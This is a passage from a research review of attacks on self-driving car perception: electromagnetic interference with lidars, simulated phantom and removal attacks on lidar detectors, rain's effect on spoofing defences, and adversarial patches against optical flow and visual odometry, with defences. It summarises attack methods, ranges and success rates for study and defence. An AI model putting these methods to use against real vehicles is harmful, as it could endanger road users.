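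MirrorGuard does not address mirrors that hide objects, curved mirrors, or moving mirrors like the one Nagata's team uses to corrupt localization in the *MirrorDrift* attack. The real attack recordings all come from one site, one lidar model and a speed of about 8 km/h. Rain, fog and night remain untested, and glass buildings and wet roads need their own test because they also produce reflections. No real car has yet driven with MirrorGuard active.

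### Disturbing the lidar's electronics

Radio-frequency signals can reach a lidar without passing through its lens. The receiver converts each echo into a small electrical signal, and the wires carrying that signal can also act as antennas. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this effect to attack five commercial lidars in *PhantomLiDAR*, presented in 2025.

The mildest attack shifted the apparent arrival time of an echo and changed the measured distance by about 10 cm. In simulated tests on KITTI data, five detectors kept more than 92% of their original accuracy under this attack, so it is not very dangerous on its own.

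A stronger signal can overwhelm the receiver and make points disappear. The researchers also removed points by disturbing the sensors that monitor the lidar's condition. During one attack, the VLP-16's temperature reading jumped between −200 and 150 °C instead of staying near 40 °C. The lidar apparently registered a fault and discarded its measurements. As the researchers weakened the signal, the points returned gradually if the receiver had been overwhelmed, but suddenly if the lidar had registered a fault.

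Some lidars shut down until someone restarted them, probably because the signal disturbed the component that measures the scanning mechanism's movement. The table shows which effects the researchers observed.

| Lidar | Pulse protection | Points removed | Distance errors | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | all | yes | yes |
| Robosense RS-16 | timing randomization | all | yes | no |
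| Robosense Bpearl | timing randomization, coded pulses | some | no | no |
| Robosense M1 | timing randomization, coded pulses | some | yes | yes |
| Robosense M1P | timing randomization, coded pulses | some | yes | no |

Injecting points requires a signal synchronized with the lidar. A radio signal, unlike laser light, can reach the receiver whichever way it faces. Jin and colleagues injected more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16 scan, which formed a wall almost all the way around the sensor. They describe this as five times the previous record of about 3,000 points at the same rotation speed, but Sato and colleagues had injected over 6,500 with a laser, so the advantage is probably smaller. Jin's team also produced a pedestrian-shaped phantom in both the VLP-16 and the RS-16.

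The main limitation is range. The removal attack hid a car from a detector when the antenna was up to 5.5 m from a VLP-16. Shutting down the sensor worked only within 30 cm of the VLP-16 and 50 cm of the M1. The researchers did not report a maximum range for injection, so injecting 16,000 points may not be possible at 5.5 m.

The removal attack needs little aiming within its range. At 1 m, it still hid the car when the antenna pointed 35 degrees to the side of the lidar. The team also attacked a lidar on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. The lidar failed to detect the attackers' car in 87.2% of scans when they drove close to it, and in 83.5% when they attacked from the roadside during a turn.

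Timing randomization and coded pulses did not stop electromagnetic interference from removing points, because the interference disturbs the receiver or the monitoring sensors without imitating an echo. A narrower receiving angle would not help, since the signal bypasses the optics. The interference might also disrupt extra lidars on the same roof at the same time, because it needs little aiming, although different models are vulnerable at different frequencies.

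Some software checks should still work. The alarm that Cao and colleagues designed for empty sectors should detect a scan with large gaps, and CARLO could reject a sparse phantom. A dense wall would be harder to reject from the points alone. A car could also monitor the lidar's own diagnostics, since a temperature of −200 °C is impossible. None of these checks would restore the missing points, but a camera could substitute for the lost data if the interference did not affect it too.

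Jin and colleagues propose conductive shielding, filters that block unwanted frequencies, and circuits that cancel interference common to two wires. They tested none of these, and note that such protection adds cost and complexity. Their results suggest that better engineering helps, since the Bpearl showed no distance errors and the M1P, unlike the older M1, did not shut down. But commercial lidars already undergo interference testing before sale, so they recommend stricter standards. They have not tried the attack on a production car with its full set of sensors and safety systems.

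## A 2026 test of nine lidar detectors under simulated attack

Most of the detectors in the attack studies described so far are several years old. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology released ATLAS, a benchmark that tests newer ones against simulated attacks. It alters 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset by adding phantoms or removing real vehicles. The most accurate detectors tended to be better at finding partly erased vehicles, but they also mistook more phantoms for real objects.

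### Simulating the two attacks

Each drive lasts about 20 seconds and alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 attacked ones, or 3.2 seconds of each.

To make a phantom, the researchers copied the lidar points of a real vehicle from elsewhere in the dataset, much as PLA-LiDAR replays a recorded object with a laser. The weakest phantoms have 100 to 200 points and the strongest 500 to 1,000. Some stay 15 to 20 m ahead of the moving car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. Others are stationary, like a parked vehicle, and the car comes within 15 to 20 m of them only at the end of the attack. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a stationary phantom first appears about 60 m away.

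The software assigns every point to a laser beam. A false point hides any real points behind it in the same beam. It disappears if a real object is in front of it. This last rule is slightly too strict, because a bright false pulse can displace a weaker echo from a nearer object.

To simulate removal, the software follows a real vehicle and deletes points from a sector centred on it, between 10 and 60 degrees wide. The share of points it deletes comes from laboratory tests of A-HFR, the removal attack that fires rapidly only while the lidar scans the target. ATLAS uses the figures for the more vulnerable lidar, the Hesai AT128, which lost far more points in wide sectors than the Hesai XT32. The probability that the laser fires at all comes from road tests, and the success rate excludes scans in which it doesn't fire.

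For both attacks, success depends on whether a detected box overlaps the box of the phantom or the hidden vehicle by at least 0.7.

### More scans help against removal but not against phantoms

The table shows the results for the strongest phantoms that stay fixed relative to the ground, and for removal across 60 degrees. Accuracy is average precision on the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels, which includes objects with only a few points.

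| Detector | Data used | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy with phantoms | Phantoms accepted | Vehicles missed under removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 scan, in slices | 68.7 | 68.1 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 scan | 69.9 | 68.7 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 71.8 | 37% | 71% |
| LoGoNet | 1 scan and camera images | 68.6 | 67.9 | 37% | 68% |
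| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 68.8 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 74.5 | 46% | 53% |
| PTT | 1 scan and boxes from 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54% | 54% |

The number of scans explains this pattern better than the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to phantoms that Zhang and colleagues describe. CenterPoint-4f is CenterPoint with four scans merged into one point cloud. Merging them reduced missed vehicles from 77% to 59% but raised accepted phantoms from 32% to 45%. DSVT, which uses one scan, is more accurate than CenterPoint-4f but accepted only 37% of phantoms. Four scans of a parked car, or of a phantom that stays in one place, contain about four times as many points as one, which makes either easier to recognize.

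The nine results are also not fully independent, because four of the detectors share a first stage. PTT and both versions of MSF refine boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes, and *MSF* (2023) describes training the refinement stage separately. The strong correlation that the researchers report between resisting one attack and failing against the other (R² = 0.87) therefore rests on fewer than nine separate designs.

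LoGoNet's camera gave it no advantage against phantoms, even though the attack left the images unchanged. LoGoNet uses image features to enrich the lidar data and doesn't check whether the two sensors agree. Older fusion detectors that first look for a car in the image had rejected most ordinary phantoms.

Removing points across 20 degrees was the most damaging setting, causing detectors to miss between 94% and 100% of vehicles. A detector that uses one scan cannot avoid this, because the simulation deletes every point in the sector. At 60 degrees, it leaves one point in ten. The 20-degree result is more informative about detectors that also use earlier data. PTT missed 99% of the vehicles even though it could use its own earlier boxes.

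These detectors depend mainly on the newest scan. When the attack removed points across 40 degrees, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of vehicles in the first attacked scan and about 90% once all four of its scans were corrupted. When the newest scan was clean again, the miss rate fell to about 15%, even though the other three were still corrupted. The detectors can therefore recover quickly, but older scans cannot make up for a sustained attack. A separate tracker might keep following a hidden vehicle for longer, but ATLAS tests only detectors.

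### Why average precision hides the phantoms

MSF-8f accepted 54% of the strongest phantoms, yet its average precision fell by only 0.3 points. PTT accepted half of them and lost nothing.

The score counts every labelled object in every scan. About half of the scans contain a phantom, so MSF-8f reported roughly one extra vehicle every four scans. Waymo's annotators marked about 50 objects per scan, so there is one false box for every 200 real objects, which barely affects the score. The score is also an average over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a loss of 0.9 points on vehicles lowers it by only 0.3. But one false car in the lane ahead can make a vehicle brake.

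DSVT is an apparent exception, but most of its 2.2-point drop probably has another cause, because 1.9 of those points were already missing with the weakest phantoms, which it accepted only 18% of the time. Removal affects the score more, because a 60-degree sector covers a sixth of the scene and everything in it loses lidar points. MSF-8f's score fell from 74.4 to 71.4.

Ignoring uncertain detections would not solve the problem. For most detectors and types of phantom, at least 20% of the false detections had a confidence above 0.7.

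### Do pasted objects teach detectors to accept phantoms?

Zhang and colleagues suspect a common training technique called ground-truth sampling, which copies the points of labelled objects from some training scenes into others to give the detector more examples. In *What You See is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) point out that this often ignores occlusion, for example when a trailer is pasted behind a wall that should hide it. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) notes that pasted objects can even end up inside a wall. For detectors that use several scans, *MGTANet* (2022) describes pasting the object into neighbouring scans as well and preserving its motion. An attacker who replays a recorded car similarly inserts its points into a new scene, and the detector has learned to label the result as a vehicle.

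This could also help explain a 2020 finding by Sun and colleagues that detectors accept the sparse points a half-hidden car would produce, even when nothing blocks the view. They attributed this to the design of the networks, but two of their three detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN, are among those that Hu and colleagues list as using pasted objects in training.

A simpler explanation for the ATLAS results is that detectors that recognize more real vehicles should also recognize more phantoms, whether or not their training included pasted objects. The phantoms are copies of real vehicles, with up to 1,000 points and mostly correct occlusion.

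The researchers' test does not settle the question. They wanted to rule out another possible cause, that a detector's memory carries false points forward and amplifies them, so they built a memory module called LOT (latent occupancy tracking) and added it to PHiM, a detector that two of them had helped design. LOT predicts which parts of the scene are occupied, averages the prediction with the current data, and discards doubtful points before the detector looks for objects.

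| Test | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Vehicles missed, 10-degree removal | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Vehicles missed, 20-degree removal | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Vehicles missed, 60-degree removal | 86.8% | 82.3% |
| Phantoms accepted, standing still, 100–200 points | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Phantoms accepted, standing still, 300–500 points | 24.4% | 30.2% |
| Phantoms accepted, standing still, 500–1,000 points | 31.7% | 32.3% |
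| Phantoms accepted, moving with the car, 500–1,000 points | 28.2% | 27.5% |

LOT slightly reduced misses at every sector width. It increased accepted phantoms in five of the six injection settings, and by 2.4 percentage points on average across all six. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors building up over time cannot explain the increase, because LOT filters the data early and the attack is confined to one scan. They take the result as support for their theory about pasted objects.

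That conclusion goes too far, because the test did not vary the pasting. LOT also made PHiM more accurate without an attack, so the simpler explanation fits equally well. The training used different slices of the same scan, so PHiM did not learn to detect a car's sudden appearance. Both versions were also weak detectors, because they were trained on only a twentieth of the training data. PHiM scored 68.7 in the main comparison and 72.1 in *Towards Streaming LiDAR Object Detection with Point Clouds as Egocentric Sequences* (2025), which introduced it.

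A better experiment would train the same detector with and without pasted objects and then attack both versions. If the version without pasting accepted fewer phantoms but still found as many real cars with similar numbers of points, pasting would be a likely cause. If it found fewer of both, the phantoms probably succeed because they look like real cars. A third version, trained with pasted objects that respect occlusion, would show whether the physically impossible scenes are the problem.

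Hu and colleagues have already trained such versions of a detector based on PointPillars, but only to compare their accuracy on nuScenes. Without pasting, average precision was 31.3 overall and 39.3 for buses. With ordinary pasting, it was 33.5 and 51.1. When they also deleted the real points that would have blocked the view of a pasted object, it rose to 34.0 and 53.0. Making pasting more realistic would therefore avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from giving it up.

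There is some independent evidence that pasting can distort what a detector learns. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) found that pasting made detectors worse at recognizing some kinds of object in data from a different lidar or dataset, though the study did not involve phantoms.

### What the success rates leave out

The strict overlap threshold exaggerates the success of removal, because a real car with a slightly misplaced box counts as hidden. It also understates how often phantoms succeed, because a phantom with a misplaced box counts as rejected even though the vehicle might still brake for it.

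This could also explain part of the main contrast. A detector that draws more precise boxes will pass the threshold more often for both real cars and phantoms, so it will seem better against removal and worse against injection. Repeating the analysis with a lower threshold would show how much of the contrast remains.

The detectors would also have missed some vehicles without an attack, and the researchers don't describe subtracting these from the removal rates. The misses just after an attack give a rough idea of how many there are. As soon as the newest scan was clean, CenterPoint-4f missed about 15% of the target vehicles and PTT about 10%, and leftover corrupted data may have caused some of those misses. Ordinary misses therefore probably explain only a small part of these two detectors' removal rates, though the weaker detectors' rates may include more of them.

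Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need checking with real attack hardware. The simulated phantoms keep their shape perfectly, but attackers have produced shapes this detailed with a laser only on older lidars such as the VLP-16. Timing randomization would scatter a phantom's points. The injection results therefore show how a detector responds to a well-made phantom, but not how easily an attacker could get one into a modern lidar.

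### How rain weakens the defences

ATLAS does not test the older defences or examine weather separately. *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, 2026) covers both for rain. The study comes from the Singapore research agency A*STAR, Nanyang Technological University and Imperial College London.

Raindrops scatter and absorb light on its way to an object and back. The study models the strength of an echo from distance z as

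P = (ρ/z²) · e^(−2αz), with α = 0.01 · R^0.6

where ρ is the object's reflectivity and R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. In heavy rain of 30 mm per hour, an echo from 20 m away has about 5% of its strength in dry weather. An attack pulse from the same distance crosses the rain only once and keeps about 21%, so rain weakens genuine echoes more than false ones. It also makes the lidar's pulses harder for an attacker to receive, which limits where the attack equipment can stand.

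A wet road has a larger effect on the defences. The water reflects the lidar's light away from the sensor, like a mirror. *Rain-Reaper* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 real scans of a wet road with 100 of a dry one and found over 88% fewer ground points on the wet road. Shadow-Catcher needs road points behind a phantom to expose it, and the wet road left so few that the defence stopped working for phantoms more than 10 m away.

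CARLO should have a similar problem, because a beam that never returns leaves no point for it to count. The researchers inferred this from CARLO's design and did not run CARLO itself. Buildings and vehicles behind the phantom would still return some light, so CARLO might do better in a busy street than on an empty road.

Their case against checks for consistency over time is weaker. In simulation, a car 13 m away returned about 100 points in rain of 10 mm per hour and 50 at 40 mm per hour. The researchers did not test 3D-TC2 or ADoPT, but argue that such changes would cause false alarms in both, since rain can increase from 2 to 12 mm per hour in under 30 seconds. ADoPT compares only the last ten scans, which takes about a second at ten scans per second, and the rain would change little in that time.

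The team also developed an attack that needs very few points. A genetic algorithm tries many selections of points from a simulated car, combines the best ones and repeats, until it finds the points that affect the detector most. In 100 KITTI scenes, 20 such points fooled PointPillars 94% of the time and SECOND 96%. The attack challenges CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, whose designers had tested them on phantoms with more points.

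The 2026 simulations by Capraru and colleagues hardly support their claim that rain reduces the number of points an attacker needs. The attack used 20 points in clear weather and still used 20 in nearly all the rain tests. It used as few as two only at the longest distances, where a real car also returned very few points. The reduction therefore seems to come from choosing the points well.

In the simulations, the success rate also depended heavily on the overlap threshold. With a VLP-16 in moderate rain and the phantom 20 to 24 m away, it fell from 100% at a 10% threshold to zero at an 85% threshold. Each figure appears to come from only five distances. In heavy rain, PointPillars detected a real car at this range only 20% of the time, even without an attack.

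Neither study involved firing a laser through rain, and the 2026 simulation did not include wet roads. The researchers recommend defences that adjust their thresholds to the weather. That may help where rain only reduces the number of points, but no threshold can help Shadow-Catcher if the road returns no light. A vehicle would then have to rely on another sensor, or drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which Shadow-Catcher still works.

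## Printed patches that corrupt optical flow

Optical flow may be easier to disturb than lidar, because the attacker needs only a printed pattern. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) presented the first such attack. Later research attributed its success to how FlowNetC, an older network, matches its two input images, and found that newer networks mostly resist small patches. Larger patches can still mislead a system that estimates its own path from optical flow.

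### Searching for a pattern that reverses motion

Ranjan and colleagues wanted one pattern that would work in any street scene and anywhere in the image. They found it by repeating three steps on about 32,000 KITTI images:

1. Paste the patch into two consecutive images at a random position, with its size changed by up to 5% and its angle by up to 10 degrees.
2. Estimate the optical flow with and without the patch.
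3. Use the network's gradients to adjust the patch so that the two estimates point in more opposite directions.

If the network estimates a movement of (u, v) without the patch and (ũ, ṽ) with it, the cosine of the angle between the two is

cos θ = (uũ + vṽ) / (√(u² + v²) · √(ũ² + ṽ²))

The search minimizes the average of this value. Suppose the network originally estimates that a point moves by (3, 4) pixels. If the patch changes the estimate to (−3, −4), the cosine is (−9 − 16)/(5 × 5) = −1, the lowest possible value. A 90-degree turn, to (−4, 3), gives 0. The cosine ignores length, so an estimate of (6, 8) gives 1, the same as no change, even though it is 5 pixels from the original. The researchers therefore used endpoint error to measure the damage.

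The search compares the network's output with the patch to its output without it, so it doesn't require the true motion, which KITTI provides for just 200 image pairs. The patch stayed in the same place in both images, like a sticker on the car's windscreen, so the correct flow on the patch was zero.

### Errors far from the patch

The table shows the average endpoint error, in pixels, for four patch sizes, each given as a share of the image. FlowNetC and FlowNet2, which chains several FlowNets together, are encoder-decoder networks. The other three are pyramid networks, which work from low to high resolution.

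| Network | No patch | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

A patch covering 0.5% of the image nearly tripled FlowNetC's error. A patch of about this size disturbed the flow in up to half the image, and in many scenes it erased the motion of objects. Errors on the patch alone could not explain the increase, because the flow there would have to be wrong by about 25.7/0.005 ≈ 5,100 pixels, four times the width of the image. In PWC-Net and Back2Future, the damage stayed within the patch.

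An attacker is unlikely to know which network a car uses. Ranjan and colleagues therefore computed one patch using both FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, then tested it on several methods, moving it as if it were attached to something in the scene. FlowNetC's error rose from 14.56 to 86.12 pixels, even though they had not used FlowNetC to compute the patch. The patch had almost no effect on the three pyramid networks, including PWC-Net. It also barely affected two classical methods, which estimate flow without a neural network. EpicFlow's error rose from 4.52 to 4.66 pixels, and LDOF's stayed at about 9.2.

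The researchers then printed this patch, placed it in a real scene and filmed it. It disrupted FlowNetC whether or not the camera moved, and FlowNet2 mainly when the camera moved. When a person covered the patch, FlowNetC's flow returned to normal. The researchers gave no error figures for this demonstration, and it did not involve a car. Geiger (2020), a member of the team, showed the patch attached to a desk lamp in a talk also called *Attacking Optical Flow*, and said that such attacks work in the physical world "to some extent".

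The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reported in *Color patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track* (2019) that the pattern took three or four hours to make. The team had warned major carmakers months earlier, but the institute called the risk to cars on the road extremely low. Michael Black, another member of the team, said only that optical flow "may be a component" of existing systems.

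### Why repeated patterns confuse the matching step

Ranjan and colleagues blamed the encoder-decoder design. As evidence, they gave the networks two identical images of random noise, for which the correct flow is zero everywhere. Adding the patch to both images raised the average size of FlowNetC's output from 0.1 to 78.6, and the disturbance grew as it passed through later layers. PWC-Net predicted large movements at low resolution with or without the patch, but corrected them at higher resolution.

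Schrodi and colleagues found a counterexample in FlowNetS, which is also an encoder-decoder network. A patch covering 2.1% of the image raised its error only from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels, even in the worst position. Unlike FlowNetC, FlowNetS has no correlation layer to match regions of the two images.

They also found a mistake in the 2019 experiments. Ranjan's team had scaled the images' brightness values differently from the training images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2. With the right scaling, the worst-case error from the largest patch fell from 43.14 to 13.36 pixels for FlowNet2 and from 197.00 to 51.99 pixels for FlowNetC. Most of FlowNet2's apparent weakness therefore came from the mistake, and FlowNetC was the only network that small patches seriously disrupted.

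Schrodi and colleagues traced the attack on FlowNetC to its correlation layer. They attacked the network and replaced the output of one part at a time with that part's output from a run with a harmless noise patch in the same place. Under attack, the average error was 25.95 pixels. Replacing the correlation layer's output reduced it to 12.67, while replacing the output of a connection that bypasses this layer raised it to 28.36.

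The patches that the search produces contain repeated patterns that create a form of the aperture problem. Suppose a patch has vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels and doesn't move between the two images. A small region of it matches the second image perfectly at a shift of zero and at shifts of four or eight pixels to the left or right. The correlation layer outputs many strong matches, only one of which is correct. Later layers spread the false matches into the surrounding area, where they outweigh the correct ones.

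A network can avoid the confusion if each region it compares is large enough to include something besides the pattern, but FlowNetC's 31-pixel regions fit entirely inside most of the patches.

If this explanation is right, an attacker doesn't need to compute a pattern. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin black and white stripes by hand and tested it on FlowNetC. In the worst position, a disc 102 pixels wide raised the error from 11.50 to 46.12 pixels, close to the 52.66 from a computed patch. Thin, high-contrast stripes worked best, especially when they were vertical or horizontal. Streets already contain railings and shutters with similar patterns, so FlowNetC would probably make some of these errors without an attacker.

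The effect of the disc's size also matched the theory. At a typical position, a disc 25 pixels wide, too small to contain a 31-pixel region, hardly changed FlowNetC's error, which was 11.66 pixels. A disc 51 pixels wide, large enough to contain that region, raised the error to 15.81 pixels.

### Repairing FlowNetC and weakening RAFT

Schrodi and colleagues then changed the part of FlowNetC that processes each image before the correlation layer. They replaced the single filter at each resolution level with four smaller ones, which enlarged the regions from 31 to 103 pixels across. They also adopted RAFT's training procedure. In the opposite experiment, they gave RAFT the original FlowNetC encoder and removed its second encoder, which supplies extra information about the scene.

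The table gives the average error in pixels with the striped disc in the worst position.

| Network | No patch | 25 px wide | 51 px wide | 102 px wide | 153 px wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 16.66 | 29.08 | 46.12 | 52.27 |
| Repaired FlowNetC | 9.95 | 11.14 | 11.74 | 13.08 | 13.64 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 14.82 | 16.10 | 16.87 | 16.26 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 7.08 | 7.44 | 8.69 | 8.96 |
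| Weakened RAFT | 6.33 | 13.61 | 16.61 | 19.12 | 20.99 |

The repair removed most of the damage. Better training probably contributed, but the error also generally fell as the researchers enlarged the regions in intermediate versions of the network. Computed patches worked no better than stripes against the repaired version. Spacing out the points that each filter samples also enlarges the regions, but the version with the widest spacing had an error of 18.81 pixels even without an attack.

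Region size doesn't fully explain RAFT's resistance, however. Its regions are 106 pixels wide and would just fit inside the largest disc, yet RAFT resisted that disc. Schrodi and colleagues think RAFT's all-pixel comparison at several scales also helps. Results from the weakened version support the idea that several features contribute. With the 102-pixel disc, either change alone raised RAFT's worst-case error to only 10 or 11 pixels, while both together raised it to 19.12.

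The 53% increase in RAFT's error with the largest disc applies only to the worst position in each image. At a typical position, the disc did not increase the error. A roadside attacker cannot control exactly where the patch appears in a moving car's camera, so the worst case would be hard to achieve.

### Changing the whole image

An attacker who can edit every pixel has much more power. Schrodi and colleagues changed pixels by at most 2% of the brightness range and made networks output the motion from a different street scene, or a flow field in the shape of the number 42. They computed the changes separately for each pair of images. The method also worked on networks that resist patches. In a test on ten image pairs, the estimates were closer to the chosen flow than to the true one.

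This is consistent with the patch results, because the attack requires access that someone at the roadside does not have. The researchers also looked for one set of small changes that would work on all images, but the networks were largely unaffected. RAFT could therefore be fairly safe from a sticker on a van but defenceless against malware that edits the camera feed.

Training on altered images made the networks more robust to this attack, but with the strongest alterations, RAFT's error on clean images rose from 5.47 to 10.15 pixels.

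### Building a patch by querying the network

*BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds patches without gradients, using only the network's output. An attacker might get that output by buying a car and finding a way to read its flow estimates. The paper cites a hacker who extracted distance estimates from Tesla's software in a similar way.

A colour patch of 80 × 80 pixels has 19,200 adjustable values, too many to test one by one. BadPart starts with coloured vertical stripes and changes one small square at a time. It queries the network with 20 random variations of the square, then averages them, giving positive weights to those that increased the error and negative weights to those that reduced it. Like a gradient, the average indicates roughly how to change the square to increase the error. When a change no longer helps, BadPart moves to another square. It soon favours areas where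 the error is already large, and it uses smaller squares as the search continues.

Cheng and colleagues computed the patches on 100 KITTI scenes and tested them on another 100, always placing them in the centre of the image. The table shows the error in pixels for patches covering 2% of the image, after up to a million queries. The "best rival" is the most successful of three black-box methods that the researchers adapted from attacks on image classifiers.

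| Network | Best rival | BadPart | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 447.60 | 1,212.13 | 3,585.12 |
| FlowNet2 | 7.31 | 32.42 | 725.30 |
| PWC-Net | 1.90 | 5.26 | 149.30 |

These errors are much larger than the earlier ones partly because they are measured only on the patch. PWC-Net's error of 5.26 pixels on 2% of the image adds only about 0.1 pixels to the overall average. FlowNetC's error exceeds the image's width of 1,024 pixels, so software could easily reject such an estimate as impossible.

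The white-box column shows that PWC-Net is less robust than its average error suggests. A patch that causes an error of 149 pixels in a small area would matter if it were on the back of the car ahead. Finding a patch was also easier than in 2019, because the patch stayed in one position and the objective rewarded large errors instead of reversed directions.

BadPart needs many queries. Against FlowNet2, the error was 2.85 pixels after 30,000 queries and 19.63 after 300,000. The 300,000 queries took an hour on one graphics card, but would take three and a half days at one query per second. The attacker has to compute the patch only once, though. Patches computed on KITTI worked about as well on nuScenes images against FlowNetC, and a version designed for random positions still caused an error of 484 pixels.

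The researchers tested BadPart against two existing defences. One of them, Blacklight, looks for queries that closely resemble earlier ones, which often reveal a black-box search. It detected none of BadPart's queries, because the search used varying images and added random noise to each. This kind of defence also would not protect a car if the attacker sent all the queries to a different car.

The second defence, local gradient smoothing, blurs areas with unusually fine detail. On clean images it blurred 17% to 20% of the area and changed the three flow networks' estimates by 28% to 38%, so Cheng and colleagues considered it impractical. *Detection Defenses* (2023) had already called such patch-removal methods an "empty promise" for optical flow.

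All of BadPart's tests were digital. The researchers say it remains unclear how to carry out a query-based attack with a printed patch, since lighting, distance and viewing angle would all affect it.

### From wrong flow to a wrong path

Errors in optical flow can also corrupt visual odometry, the estimate of a vehicle's own movement. In the TartanVO system (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020), PWC-Net first estimates the optical flow between two images. A second network then converts the flow into the camera's movement and rotation. Adding up these small steps gives the camera's path.

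Errors also add up from one image to the next. If a vehicle travels 10 m in a straight line over 60 images and the software adds a false turn of 0.5 degrees at each one, its estimated heading ends up off by 30 degrees and its estimated position by 2.6 m.

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, computed patches to maximize these errors. They optimized for the distance between the estimated and true positions along the path rather than the error in the flow. In simulation, a drone flew towards a building with a 30 m square patch on its side. The patch filled 22% of the image on average.

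They also filmed 48 short flights of a real drone in an indoor arena, but added the patch to the recorded images digitally, adjusting for perspective and lighting. The patch filled about 9% of the image. The table gives the position error at the end of the path as a percentage of the distance travelled. The figures without an attack were calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

| Test | Distance | No attack | Patch |
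|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, separate patch for each path | 10 m | 26% | 103% |
| Simulated, one patch for all paths | 10 m | 26% | 80% |
| Simulated, one patch, new starting points | 10 m | 26% | 61% |
| Simulated, drone steering by its estimates | 45 m | 63% | 71% |
| Real footage, separate patch for each path | 1.56 m | 15% | 34% |
| Real footage, one patch for all paths | 1.56 m | 15% | 22% |
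| Real footage, one patch, new starting points | 1.56 m | 15% | 19% |

A real attacker cannot know the exact path in advance, so the rows with new starting points are the most realistic of the tests on recorded paths. In simulation, the patch more than doubled the error. TartanVO received the true length of each step, which a single camera cannot measure, so the patch mainly corrupted direction. On a straight path, an error of 26% is equivalent to a heading 15 degrees off, and 61% to one 35 degrees off. Random patches and scrambled versions of the computed patch did not increase the error, so the computed pattern was responsible.

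The other results are less alarming. In the real footage, the patch increased the error on new paths from about 23 to 30 cm. In the simulation where the drone steered by its own estimates, it was about 28 m off after 45 m even without an attack, and the patch added less than 4 m. A navigation system that inaccurate would be unusable, so this test is weak evidence of what a patch would do to a good one.

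The effect also depended strongly on the patch's size. When the patch filled 10% of the simulated image, the error on new paths was 48%, and at 7.5% it was 31%, only slightly above the normal 26%. To fill 7.5% of a typical camera image, a patch would have to be very large or very close to the car.

The attack worked even though PWC-Net had resisted the small patches in the earlier studies. The new patches were much larger, and even small flow errors can matter if they all shift the path in the same direction. The second network may also be a weak point. Nemcovsky and colleagues computed their patches through both networks and reported only path errors, so their results don't show how much of the error came from the optical flow.

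A car would normally have other ways to check its position, such as wheel and inertial sensors, which measure movement without relying on the camera. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) points out that visual odometry is also only one part of a SLAM system, which is meant to keep the whole path and map consistent.

But SLAM can be attacked too. Nemcovsky and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which highly textured patches made SLAM software wrongly detect a return to a place it had already visited. *Adversary is on the Road* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacks visual SLAM with patches designed to go unnoticed, and proposes a defence that checks for abnormal textures.

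Many visual odometry systems match a limited number of distinctive points between images instead of using optical-flow networks, but they can also be attacked. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori used a patch whose content moves steadily in one direction, much like the moving phantom wall that Nagata's team used against lidar. The patch caused serious position errors, though only in simulation.

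## Defences for optical flow and the attacks that test them

Some defences find a printed patch in the camera image and remove it before the network estimates motion. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues tested two such defences, local gradient smoothing (LGS) and inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP), on seven flow networks. On street recordings, both defences made all seven networks less accurate when there was no patch. Only FlowNetC, the network that small patches disrupt most, gained much protection, and patches designed with the defence in mind weakened that protection.

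### Finding a patch by its edges

Computed patches usually contain many abrupt colour changes. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) used this to protect image classifiers in *Local Gradients Smoothing*. LGS works in three steps:

1. It measures the gradient at each pixel, meaning how steeply the brightness changes there. It then rescales the values so that the weakest gradient in the image is 0 and the strongest is 1.
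2. It divides the image into small overlapping blocks and marks those whose gradients exceed a threshold.
3. In the marked blocks, it multiplies each pixel's brightness by 1 − λg, or by zero if that is negative. Here g is the rescaled gradient and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Naseer and colleagues used a λ of up to 2.3. At 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness. Scheurer and colleagues used a λ of 15, at which LGS blackens any pixel with g above 1/15 in a marked block instead of smoothing it.

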